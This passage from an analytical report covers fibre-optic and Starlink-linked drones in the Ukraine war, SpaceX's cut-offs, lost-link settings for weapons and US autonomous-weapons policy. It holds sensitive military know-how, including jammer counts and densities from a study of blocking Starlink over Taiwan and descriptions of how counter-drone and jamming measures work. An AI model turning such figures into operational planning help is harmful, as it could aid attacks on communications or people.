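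Both armies are also putting the cable on other kinds of drone. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, a Russian state newspaper, reported in June 2026 that Ukraine was making heavy bomber drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, said in November that Russia had increased its use of fibre-optic Molniyas, which fly at 50 metres and reach up to 30 kilometres. Groups with far less money have adopted the cable too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine’s drone weakness* mentions reports of fibre-optic FPV drones among rebels in Mali and Myanmar.

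### Weight, range and broken fibre

Most Ukrainian units fly fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Spools are getting longer, and a Russian spool technician told Zvezda, the Russian Defence Ministry's television channel, that 10 kilometres once counted as an achievement but crews now work with 50. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that Jiangxi Guangbo offers spools of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres on the Russian market. A drone can't reach as far past the front line as its spool is long, because it uses up fibre climbing and going round obstacles, and its crew has to sit some distance behind the line.

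The spool is heavy, so crews need a bigger drone or a smaller warhead. Forces News' *Are Ukrainian and Russian electronic jamming-resistant drones unstoppable?* puts a 10-kilometre reel at 1.5 kilograms, as much as the largest charge on the FPV drones Jajcay flew. Canisters can weigh up to 5 kilograms, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Samuel Bendett of CNAS says in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* that the drones become larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot. Some manufacturers are trying to save weight with spools that have no frame.

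The cable also limits how the drone can fly. Braszko compares its drag to a sail that gets harder to control as more fibre trails behind. If the drone circles an object, the fibre can wrap around it and break. Bohdan, a Ukrainian operator, told Euromaidan Press that long flights have to be low and straight so that the cable doesn't sag or catch on something. These limits make it harder to circle back for a second look at a target, although the pilot can still slow the drone down or land it nearby.

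A break in the cable cuts off both video and commands. The fibre can fail if the drone's own propeller hits it, if another drone flies through it, or if someone wound it badly. Drone makers use fibre without the sheath of an ordinary internet cable, and one Ukrainian manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that a kink or an uneven layer is enough to ruin a spool. One crew's vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Some systems carry a backup radio in case the cable breaks, but an enemy can jam the radio and can detect it when it transmits.

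Yas estimated that a working fibre-optic drone had about a 50% chance of striking its target. For radio drones, the chance of even reaching the target could fall to 30%. These are one commander's estimates from May 2025, when the equipment was less mature, and they suggest a real but limited improvement. Jamming did not affect the fibre-optic drones, but by this estimate about half still failed because of broken cables, pilots' mistakes and enemy fire.

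The fibre also leads back to the crew that launched the drone. Militarnyi's *National Guardsmen found enemy drone operators by following fiber optic wires* reports that Ukrainian National Guard pilots noticed a cluster of fibres shining in the sun, followed them to a Russian drone crew and killed the crew. Frost can make the fibres easier to see in winter. But Bohdan said that tracing a fibre to its operator becomes nearly impossible where enough of them cover the ground. The danger is therefore greatest for a crew that launches repeatedly from the same position in an area with little other fibre.

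### Dependence on Chinese fibre

Russia buys ready-wound spools of fibre from China and adapts its drones to fit them. Ukrainian companies had to learn to wind their own, mostly on homemade machines, and even a momentary power cut can spoil a batch. According to Safronov, Ukrainian drones struck Russia's only fibre-optic plant, in Saransk, in 2025, and Moscow then postponed for at least two years a requirement to use Russian-made fibre. The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?* found that Chinese suppliers stepped in after the strikes and raised their prices as much as threefold.

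Ukraine buys fibre in the same market. Its Defence Ministry said in 2026 that fibre prices had risen and were fluctuating by a factor of two to six, putting manufacturers with fixed-price contracts at risk. The ministry now adjusts contract prices as the cost of fibre and spools changes. Some buyers are also turning to India for fibre.

China could therefore deprive one or both armies of much of their cable by refusing to sell it, which no jammer can do, but it has not done so. Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026) found that many of the Chinese firms it investigated take payment through Russia's VTB Bank in national currencies, which keeps the trade out of reach of Western financial sanctions. Deliveries to Ukraine have also grown despite high prices. A country that expected to fight China, or to lose access to Chinese goods, would need another source of fibre before relying on these drones.

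### Attempts to stop the drones

Jammers can't disrupt a signal sent as light through a cable. But one Russian air-defence platoon commander put the chance of jamming a fibre-controlled Ukrainian bomber drone at 50-50, in remarks that Rossiyskaya Gazeta took from the Russian Defence Ministry. The commander may have meant drones that had a radio backup or also relied on satellite navigation. The commander also said that Russian troops use FPV drones, anti-aircraft guns and machine guns against these bombers.

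Most of the countermeasures that work are physical. Soldiers shoot at the drones with shotguns, which an engineer told Euromaidan Press are "fairly effective", or cut the cable with scissors or a knife if they spot it in time. Automatic turrets with radar and cameras can also shoot the drones down, but they are expensive and still need people to supply and maintain them. Tunnels of netting, kilometres long, now cover entire roads, according to the Kyiv Independent (2025). The British Army has tested a weapon that damages a drone's electronics with high-frequency radio waves, according to Forces News. It might work against fibre-optic drones because it doesn't depend on disrupting the data link, but the test was not in combat.

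None of these sources gives an interception rate. Sutea concludes that there is "no silver bullet", and Braszko judged in 2025 that attempts to detect and defeat the drones had not been very successful. But the extra weight makes the drone louder, so soldiers can listen for it, and radar can detect it whether or not it transmits. Jamming also remains somewhat useful because it forces the enemy to use drones with a heavy spool and a smaller warhead.

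Unlike jamming, guns and nets stop a drone by hitting or blocking it, and they would stop one that chose its own target just as well. Their success is therefore not a reason to take the targeting decision away from the pilot.

### Beyond the end of the spool

Cable is no use for strikes over hundreds of kilometres. It weighs 1.5 kilograms per 10 kilometres, so 500 kilometres would weigh 75 kilograms. Even good fibre would let through only about a ten-billionth of the light over that distance. Undersea cables overcome such losses with powered amplifiers along the route, but a drone could hardly lay amplifiers as it flew. Long-range drones such as the Geran therefore use mesh modems when an operator needs to steer them.

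*Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of ‘cutting-edge’ weapons*, an unsigned opinion piece on a University of Georgia website, argues that the cable works only because the front in Ukraine barely moves. It says that an army advancing over hundreds of miles would tangle its wheels in the fibre, and that an F-35 could not lead eight uncrewed aircraft on cables. The point about aircraft is hard to dispute, but the one about ground forces is easier to challenge, because Russia used the drones in a successful counteroffensive in Kursk, and its troops have used them to attack dugouts during motorcycle assaults. Those advances were short, however, and a crew that has to keep moving would get less use from a 20-kilometre spool.

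The cable is good evidence that radio video was fragile near the front, but the same article treats it as proof that remote control is inherently fragile. That goes too far, because both armies responded to some of the heaviest jamming in any war by buying a better link, in Ukraine's case for hundreds of thousands of drones a year. They were also developing machine-vision guidance, an alternative answer to jamming, so the cable was not their only option. A clearer picture and freedom from crowded frequencies were part of the cable's appeal, but its main attraction was that nobody could jam it.

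Within about 25 kilometres of the crew, jamming does not force an army to give up human pilots. Farther out, the cable becomes heavier and harder to manage, and at several hundred kilometres an operator needs a radio or satellite link to see the target.

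## Satellite links and who can switch them off

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, lets a pilot fly a drone by live video from hundreds of kilometres away, far beyond the reach of any cable. Both armies in Ukraine have used it this way. Jammers have disrupted the service in places, but the biggest interruptions to drone operations in 2026 came through SpaceX's own network, which cut off Russian users in February and in October began disconnecting Ukrainian drones that flew too fast.

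### Why Starlink is hard to jam

Many older communications satellites stay about 36,000 kilometres above one point on the equator, so a jamming crew can keep an antenna pointed at one. Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites in low orbits, and a terminal on the ground keeps switching between them. If a jammer blocks one signal, the connection moves to another satellite within seconds, according to *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by Pearls and Irritations.

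Most of the satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres and cross the sky in a few minutes. To block the uplink, a jammer would have to reach the receivers of one moving satellite after another. Each satellite also points narrow beams at small patches of ground, so a jammer far from the terminal is usually outside the beam that carries the terminal's signal.

The downlink looks easier to jam because the satellite's signal is weak by the time it arrives, but the terminal's antenna makes up for much of this disadvantage. A jammer 5 kilometres from the terminal is 110 times closer than a satellite 550 kilometres overhead, so each watt it directs at the terminal arrives about 12,000 times as strong. However, the antenna forms a narrow beam, steers it electronically across the sky, and picks up little from the ground or the horizon. On a drone, the antenna faces upward and most jammers are below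 it, so a jammer on an aircraft overhead is a much greater threat.

SpaceX can also change Starlink's software from the United States. Russian jammers reportedly had some success against the network early in the invasion, but many became ineffective after SpaceX updated the software and reconfigured the satellites. Terminals normally use GPS to work out where they are, so GPS jamming can disrupt them even when the Starlink signal is clear.

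### Attempts to block satellite links

Russia's most successful attack on a satellite network in this war was a hack, not jamming. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a network that Ukraine's military also used, run by the American company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) recounts that Ukraine asked for Starlink and received the first terminals on 28 February.

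Later attempts to jam Starlink had local effects. In May 2024, Ukrainian soldiers near Kharkiv told The New York Times that the service had slowed badly as Russian troops attacked across the border. In January 2026, Iran's government shut down the internet during mass protests, and connections through smuggled Starlink terminals were failing too. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, which works on digital rights in Iran, reported that terminals were losing about 30% of their data, and up to 80% in some places. Losses of that size would make live video unusable.

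The most detailed public estimate of how to block Starlink over a large area comes from a Chinese paper, *Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions* (2025). Gu, Yang and colleagues modelled a grid of jammers flying 5 to 9 kilometres apart at an altitude of 20 kilometres. According to Pearls and Irritations, they used real satellite data to simulate 12 hours above eastern China and calculated where on the ground a terminal could still get a usable signal.

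In the best case, 400-watt jammers with narrow beams stood 7 kilometres apart, and each blocked reception over 38.5 square kilometres on average. Taiwan covers about 36,000 square kilometres, so covering the whole island would take at least 935 jammers. With cheaper 200-watt jammers 5 kilometres apart, it would take about 2,000.

Even 935 is probably too low. An area of 38.5 square kilometres is a circle 7 kilometres across, and circles can't cover an island without overlapping. The most efficient overlapping pattern needs about 21% more, or 1,130, unless the combined signals of neighbouring jammers fill the gaps. The estimate also leaves out spare aircraft, mountains that block the jamming, and any improvements by SpaceX. The researchers had no measurements of how a real terminal picks up signals from different directions, and those measurements could raise or lower the estimate. The aircraft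 would also have to stay above Taiwan while its defenders shot at them.

Local jamming looks much more practical on the same figures. One such jammer could cover a power station and, by simple division, 22 could cover a city the size of Kyiv. But Ukraine's own forces rely on Starlink, so jamming it over Kyiv would hurt them too.

An enemy could also attack the satellites. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that two NATO countries' intelligence services suspect Russia of developing a weapon that would release clouds of shrapnel into Starlink's orbits. The Associated Press, which saw the findings, could not verify them.

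### Live pilots on Russia's long-range drones

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Importers brought terminals in through other countries and activated the accounts in the names of front people, according to The Insider. Russian troops used them mainly for communication between units and for sharing drone video. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* reports that the first attempts to mount terminals on drones came in 2024 and that a surge followed at the turn of 2026.

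ISW reports that Russia's Rubicon Centre began flying Molniya drones with Starlink terminals in November 2025. The Molniya's usual range is about 30 kilometres. By late January, Russian pilots were using the Starlink-equipped drones against vehicles on the E-50 highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad. Rubicon claimed strikes on and near the road from 26 to more than 70 kilometres behind the front.

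A larger one-way attack drone, the BM-35, appeared with a satellite terminal on 15 January. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, put its range at up to 500 kilometres, although other reports say about 200. The aircraft limits the range, rather than the satellite link, because a satellite is overhead wherever the drone goes. On 26 January BM-35s reached Kyiv, and a Russian military blogger claimed they had spent more than four hours over the city.

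For a few weeks, then, Russia could cheaply find and hit moving trucks deep behind the front while a person watched the video. Advocates of autonomy usually expect software to take over this kind of mission.

### The cut-off in February 2026

One of those drones probably led to the end of the practice. *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* (Shuster, 2026) describes a BM-35 that flew into Kyiv's government district in late January, so low that officials on the seventh floor of the Cabinet of Ministers building saw it pass below them. It crashed into a nearby building, injuring no one. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then gave SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, evidence that Russia was steering its long-range drones through Starlink.

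SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, and by 31 January terminals in Ukraine were losing their connection above a speed that different reports put at between 75 and 90 kilometres an hour. The limit did not affect a terminal in a trench, but a fixed-wing drone has to fly fast to stay in the air, and the BM-35 flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour.

The limit also stopped Ukrainian drones. Shuster was about to join a drone unit on a mission when its commander wrote that the connection now failed above 80 kilometres an hour and the unit had grounded its aircraft.

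A list of approved terminals solved most of this problem. SpaceX would serve a terminal in Ukraine only if its user had registered it, through either the military's Delta command software or civilian government services. Fedorov announced the list on 2 February, and by 5 February Russian terminals had stopped working. A person familiar with the work told Shuster that the software for the list took about a day to create.

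Ukrainian units had bought many terminals themselves, and some lost service while they waited for approval. According to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, Beskrestnov reported no serious problems because the great majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

### Effects on Russian forces

Beskrestnov called the result a catastrophe for Russia and wrote that assaults had stopped in many areas. He was advising the ministry that had organised the cut-off, but Russian commentators also reported problems. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* quotes a Moscow politician, Andrey Medvedev, who described "a hellish mess". *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) quotes a Russian soldier on an intercepted radio channel who said that all they had left were "radios, cables and pigeons".

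The clearest measurement is of the territory Ukraine retook between 11 and 15 February. It came to 201 square kilometres, mainly east of Zaporizhzhia, according to an AFP analysis of ISW data summarised in Ground News' *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances* (2026). Commanders in that area reported fewer Russian assaults for three or four days. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in BBC's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* guessed that Russia had lost half its capacity to attack.

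The cut-off probably helped these advances, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. On 10 February, Russia's internet regulator began slowing Telegram, a messaging app that many Russian units used to coordinate, although officials later postponed the measure in the war zone. In the same week, Russian forces were advancing near Sloviansk and had partly regained the initiative in Kupiansk, which doesn't fit a general collapse of command. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems".

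There is less evidence about the drones themselves. A Ukrainian brigade and a regional military spokesman both told reporters that Russia was launching fewer FPV drones in the Zaporizhzhia sector. ISW noticed that Rubicon stopped giving the locations of its strikes after 4 February. It had earlier publicised how far behind the front they were. That suggests the deep strikes on roads had become rarer, but no published count compares them before and after the cut-off.

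### What Russia used instead

Some Russian units tried to get back onto Starlink. Ukraine's security service accused a couple near Odesa of registering a terminal for the Russians in return for $30. Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service and claimed to have used it to locate 2,420 Russian terminals, a figure that nobody has independently confirmed.

Russia also turned to other links, some of which it already had.

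| Replacement | When | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh modems on drones | On Gerans since mid-2025, more widely from February 2026 | Live video, if enough equipped drones are in the air |
| Field radios and fibre-optic cable behind the front | Already in use | Communication between units |
| Gonets satellites | Already in use | Short text messages |
| Terminals for Yamal and Express satellites | Mass deliveries by 9 February | Internet access for troops, with a long delay |
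| Barrage-1, a stratospheric relay | In testing in February | Uncertain, and some Russian bloggers dismissed it |
| Rassvet satellites | First launch of 2026 in March | A low-orbit network like Starlink, but much smaller |

For flying drones, Yamal and Express satellites were a poor substitute for Starlink. They orbit at 36,000 kilometres, so a signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up and come back down. That exceeds the 0.14 seconds that ETSI's civilian standard allows for video, and the pilot's command takes another 0.24 seconds to reach the drone. Through a Starlink satellite directly overhead, the same trip takes about 0.004 seconds, plus whatever the rest of the network adds. The longer delay would hardly matter to someone approving a target from a still picture.

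Rassvet is Russia's attempt to build its own Starlink. Ukraine's military intelligence counted 32 satellites launched in March and July 2026, and the Russian state outlet Vesti repeated the figures. In November, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reported the agency's assessment that Russian forces were already using the network over Ukraine. Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* reports that Ukrainian specialists found satellite equipment inside a Molniya drone, although it is unclear how many drones carry it.

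Thirty-two satellites can't provide a continuous link. If they fly at about 800 kilometres, and a terminal needs one at least 25 degrees above the horizon, each satellite can serve about 1% of the Earth's surface at a time. All 32 would together cover any one place for at most a third of the day. Crews who need the link have to time an attack for when a satellite passes, which they can calculate in advance. The gaps should get shorter, because a third batch had reached orbit by 4 December (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*).

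Russia therefore first looked for other links. The most useful replacement link for drones was mesh control, which Russia had started using months earlier. The growth of mesh control after February can't all be a reaction to losing Starlink, but the earlier start helps explain how Russia could respond within days.

Some of Russia's other choices did not involve a link. The Ukrainian spokesman who reported fewer FPV strikes also reported more glide bombs, which fly to a location that someone chose before release. Russia was also working on Gerans that select their own targets, but it had begun that work before the cut-off. There was no clear switch from human pilots to software in the weeks after 5 February, but that is a short period, and a new targeting system takes longer to field than modems.

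### Speed limits on Ukrainian drones

Ukraine also had trouble with Starlink in October. During 2026 its forces had used drones connected through the network to hit vehicles, crossings and air defences dozens or hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Many of these drones used Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides mainly under Pentagon contracts. Starshield accounts were exempt from the speed limit that had been in place since February.

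The exemption stopped working on the night of 14 October. Drones began to lose contact at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit and the aircraft, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some of its drone missions near Huliaipole. One commander told The New York Times that his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

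Kuragina cites a count by Oko Gora, a group that tracks the war through public sources. On the first day of the disruption, it recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment than the previous month's daily average. The figure covers one day and only strikes that became public, so the true fall may have been smaller or larger. The fall also partly reflects missions that commanders cancelled, so it doesn't mean that 71% of drones in flight failed. But it coincided with the restrictions and fits what the units described.

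By the next day, drones could stay connected at up to 160 kilometres an hour, which helped but still forced faster drones to slow down. An aircraft limited to 75 kilometres an hour instead of 150 takes 80 minutes rather than 40 to cover 100 kilometres, which gives Russian gunners twice as long to shoot at it.

Kuragina says the restrictions were lifted on 24 October. On 12 November, Zelensky announced that a limit of 161 kilometres an hour was back along the entire front and over occupied territory. According to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026), he complained that interceptor drones could no longer fly fast enough to catch Russian jet-powered drones, some of which had hit their targets as a result.

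Accounts of the cause differ. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the October order to limit Ukraine's Starshield service came from inside the White House. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that a senior American official denied that President Trump had made such a request, and that the White House described a "technical malfunction". The United States was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

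The thresholds of 72 and 161 kilometres an hour look more like settings than faults, because they convert to round numbers in miles an hour (45 and 100). Someone could still have applied the settings to the wrong accounts by mistake, but the return of the same limit in November makes that less likely.

### Dependence on one company

SpaceX's control over where Starlink works affected Ukrainian operations long before 2026. In September 2022, Ukraine's security service sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Sevastopol. According to the general in charge, the boats lost their satellite link as they rounded the western tip of Crimea, and the service had to abandon the attack. Musk said that Ukraine had asked SpaceX to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol and that he had refused. In August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, their terminals stopped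 working at the border.

These cases support the view that the owner is a bigger threat to this link than a jammer, but February 2026 was not a clean test. Ukraine had a strong reason not to jam a network that its own army used, and it could ask the owner for help. Rassvet will be a better test, because Ukraine can't ask Russia to switch it off. Vivdych reports that Beskrestnov had said Ukraine had six months to develop equipment to jam it. Rassvet has far fewer satellites than Starlink, so its terminals have fewer ways around a jammed signal.

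A single network can also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025, Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX attributed the outage to internal software that runs the core of the network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported that it affected the entire front. A shorter outage followed in September.

An outage or an order from the owner can cut satellite links in every sector at once, which jamming in Ukraine has not done. A unit whose radio is jammed may be able to borrow a neighbour's relay or wait for the jamming to stop, but that doesn't help if the satellite link goes down and all its neighbours use the same satellites. The obvious protection is to give drones a second kind of link, but this adds weight and cost, and a backup radio may not reach as far.

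Ukraine is unlikely to replace Starlink soon. The Insider estimates that it had about 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025. The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026) reports that Ukraine's European allies have no ready-made alternative. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest defence company, plans to build one for the German military, but Kuragina expects an independent network for Ukraine to take years. She thinks the most realistic option is a mixture of different links and more autonomous drones.

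Losing a supplier could therefore push an army towards autonomy even if no enemy jams its communications, because a drone that needs no link keeps working whatever SpaceX or the White House decides. The pressure is weaker on a country that controls its own satellites. American forces would not expect their own government to cut them off, but they would still suffer from an outage, and an enemy such as China would have strong reasons to attack the network.

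Even for Ukraine, a human can still choose the target without a satellite link. Starlink doesn't work over Russia, yet Ukraine has repeatedly struck refineries there, which planners can choose before launch because refineries don't move. Kirill Lyukov, a drone specialist at a Ukrainian military charity, told Militarnyi that the October restrictions made no difference to those attacks.

Lacking a satellite link still limits Ukraine's strikes inside Russia. In July 2026, Zelensky asked Trump to help Ukraine get permission to use Starlink there. Mike Rounds, an American senator who heard Zelensky make the case to lawmakers, told reporters that the Ukrainians wanted to be "exactly on target" rather than "in the general area", according to Mascaro and colleagues. Moving targets are even harder to hit, because a truck may have left by the time a drone arrives. For those strikes, Ukraine still needed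 someone to see the target late in the flight, and in October its crews learned that they could lose that view overnight without warning.

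## What a weapon does when its link fails

Before launch, someone has to decide what a drone or missile will do if it loses contact with its operator. This lost-link behaviour can range from flying home to searching for new targets. The third premise of the argument from communications denial is that a weapon without a link is useless unless it selects its own targets, which leaves out most of these options.

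### Five lost-link settings

The table lists five possible settings, starting with the one that leaves least to the weapon's software.

| Setting | What the weapon does | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or self-destruct | Gives up the attack | Nobody | Many commercial quadcopters, which fly back to where they took off |
| Wait for contact | Circles or lands until an operator answers | The operator, once contact resumes | The Tomahawk in the US Navy's test, which circled until a headquarters approved the target |
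| Continue | Attacks a place or object that a person chose before the link failed | A person | A cruise missile, or a drone that its pilot has locked on to a target |
| Search for a chosen target | Looks for a particular ship or group of vehicles within a set area and time | A person, if the software finds the right one | The anti-ship missile LRASM |
| Search for a class | Attacks anything that fits a description, such as any radar or any tank | The software | The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars |

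When a weapon searches for a class of target, the weapon itself selects which target to attack. Limits on area and time don't change this under the American directive, but they reduce the number of things the weapon could hit by mistake.

The settings also differ in what an enemy gains by jamming. If the drone returns whenever it loses contact, breaking the link defeats the attack. If the drone waits, the enemy has to keep jamming until it runs low on fuel. If the drone continues to a target a person has already chosen, jamming only prevents a recall or a change of plan.

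A commander can also combine settings. For example, a missile might wait ten minutes for contact and then attack a bridge that planners chose as a backup, or crash into a lake if it can't navigate well enough to find the bridge.

### From cruise missiles to the Harpy

A cruise missile on a preset route is the simplest example of a weapon that continues without a link, because planners chose its destination before launch. A drone that its pilot has locked on to a target also continues without a link, but over a much shorter distance. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a larger relative of the small American missile described above, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. Operators gave up control only for the final dive.

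LRASM has a harder task because its target moves. In the Lockheed Martin video described earlier, the missiles have to find the one cruiser a sailor chose. If they accept any ship of the same design as a target, and a sister ship is nearby, the software may choose between the two ships.

The same problem can arise when a group of targets splits up. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they can't tell those tanks from others in the area, they are in practice searching for a class of target, even though nobody changed their orders.

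Since the early 1990s, the Harpy drone has searched for radars as a class rather than for a particular radar. Its crew chooses an area, and the drone circles there until it detects a suitable radar signal, then dives at the source. Nobody has to know beforehand which radars are in the area or where they are. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which shows that such weapons don't require recent AI. A radar is easier to identify than a truck because it transmits a signal, while a truck has to be told apart from other trucks by its appearance.

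Policy often determines where a weapon belongs in the table. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Sometimes outsiders can't tell which setting a crew used. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had attacked retreating forces without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

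A cruise missile, a locked-on drone and LRASM are all good evidence against the third premise, because each can usefully attack a target that a person chose, even without a link. The premise is strongest when nobody has found the target before contact ends, but even then "useless" is slightly too strong, since a drone that returns can bring back pictures and fly again.

### One missile and a school bus

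Suppose an army sends a small missile with a camera and an hour's fuel against a rocket launcher parked beside a country road. The link fails ten minutes before the missile arrives. A school bus is driving along the same road at 50 kilometres an hour and will pass the launcher.

If the crew has set the missile to return, the bus is safe and the launcher survives. Self-destruction is nearly as safe for the bus, as long as the missile doesn't explode above the road.

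If the missile waits for contact, the bus will probably be gone within a few minutes. Once contact resumes, the operator can check a new picture before approving the attack. If contact never resumes, the missile will run low on fuel and need another instruction, and the launcher may have left by then.

If the missile continues, the danger depends on how it finds the launcher. A missile that flies to coordinates will hit the launcher's parking place whatever is there. If its explosion is deadly within 30 metres, a 12-metre bus takes about five seconds to pass through the danger zone. If one bus passes each hour at an unpredictable time, the chance that it is in the zone at impact is about one in 700.

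If a missile instead tracks the launcher with its camera, the bus may briefly hide the launcher, and the tracking software may then follow the bus. A person chose the target in both cases, but the attack could still kill the children.

Now suppose the launcher has driven off with two others. The crew gives the missile a description of the three vehicles, a search area of four square kilometres and a limit of 15 minutes. The software has to compare every vehicle it detects with that description, and the bus is safe only if the software rejects it. If the software wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and detects 20 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is about 2%.

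Finally, suppose the crew tells the missile to attack any large military vehicle within 400 square kilometres. With the same density of traffic, it could inspect 2,000 civilian vehicles before it found a launcher. The chance of at least one false match would then be about 86%. The error rate is an assumption, but at any fixed rate, that chance grows with the number of vehicles the missile inspects. The crew might also describe the class badly, for example as "vehicles longer than ten metres", which would include the bus.

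So having a person select the target isn't always safer for bystanders. The Harpy selects its own targets but would not mistake an ordinary bus for a radar, although it might kill the passengers of a bus parked beside one. A missile flying to coordinates that a person chose can't detect the bus. Software that cancels an attack when it detects civilians, as suggested earlier, would make any setting that has the weapon attack safer.

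Another disadvantage of searching for a class of target is that the crew may know very little about the places where the missile could strike. A crew that sent a missile to search 400 square kilometres probably didn't consider this road, whereas a crew that chose one launcher could have looked at the road and found out when the school day ended.

### The American rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile carried by a drone. Designers had to ensure that if communications failed or became unreliable, the weapon would not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

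The rule did not require the weapon to return when its link failed. The weapon could wait, continue to a chosen target, or look for a particular group that an operator had selected, but the failure did not permit it to start searching for a class of targets.

Even in 2012, the directive allowed exceptions. Three senior officials could approve weapons outside the standard categories, once before formal development and again before the military put them into use. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact could in principle have gone through that review.

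The Department of Defense left the sentence about lost communications out of the 2023 version. Several other provisions cover some of the same ground:

- A semi-autonomous weapon still may engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. If its makers intend it to choose others when the link fails, it has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior review.
- A weapon has to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that fit its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A weapon without a link can only end the attack.
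- Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including failures that result from jamming or degraded communications. But the 2023 text adds an explanation that they only have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

The requirement to end the attack applies only when the weapon can't complete the attack within its limits. A missile that has lost contact but is still on course for a chosen bridge can therefore continue.

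A drone meant to search for a class of targets after losing its link therefore needed senior approval under the 2012 text and generally still does. But the 2023 text dropped a direct design requirement. The old rule covered what the weapon would do without a link, while the new text defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers intend it to engage. If a software fault made a drone attack an unselected truck after losing contact, the drone would have directly violated the old rule. Under the new text, compliance depends on whether the designers had done enough to make such a failure unlikely.

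Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, doesn't mention the missing sentence in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), his commentary on the most significant changes. He says the new text clarifies that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, apart from the listed exceptions. He also concludes from the new limit on area that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but this doesn't remove the general requirement for limits.

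The directive may change again. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The paragraph ordering the update calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but includes no rule for lost communications. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would avoid weakening safeguards in such a short time. He warned that an enemy might trigger accidents by manipulating weapons that the military had fielded too quickly.

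The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports detailed plans for a new command to bring together the military's drone programmes but does not mention a revised directive. It is too early to say whether the revision restores the 2012 rule, keeps the 2023 wording or loosens it.

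NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive, a human operator has "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Since the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, the official may have meant only that a person decides to use the weapon and remains responsible for it.

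### Whether a decision before launch is enough

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon that selects its own targets even if nobody can guide or override it after launch (Wood 2026). In his view, they control it if they understand it well enough to foresee its effects and set suitable limits beforehand.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander could keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers probably aren't. The commander could also require several sensors to agree, add a camera, or load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not attack. A short range or a timer that switches the weapon off after an hour would limit it further.

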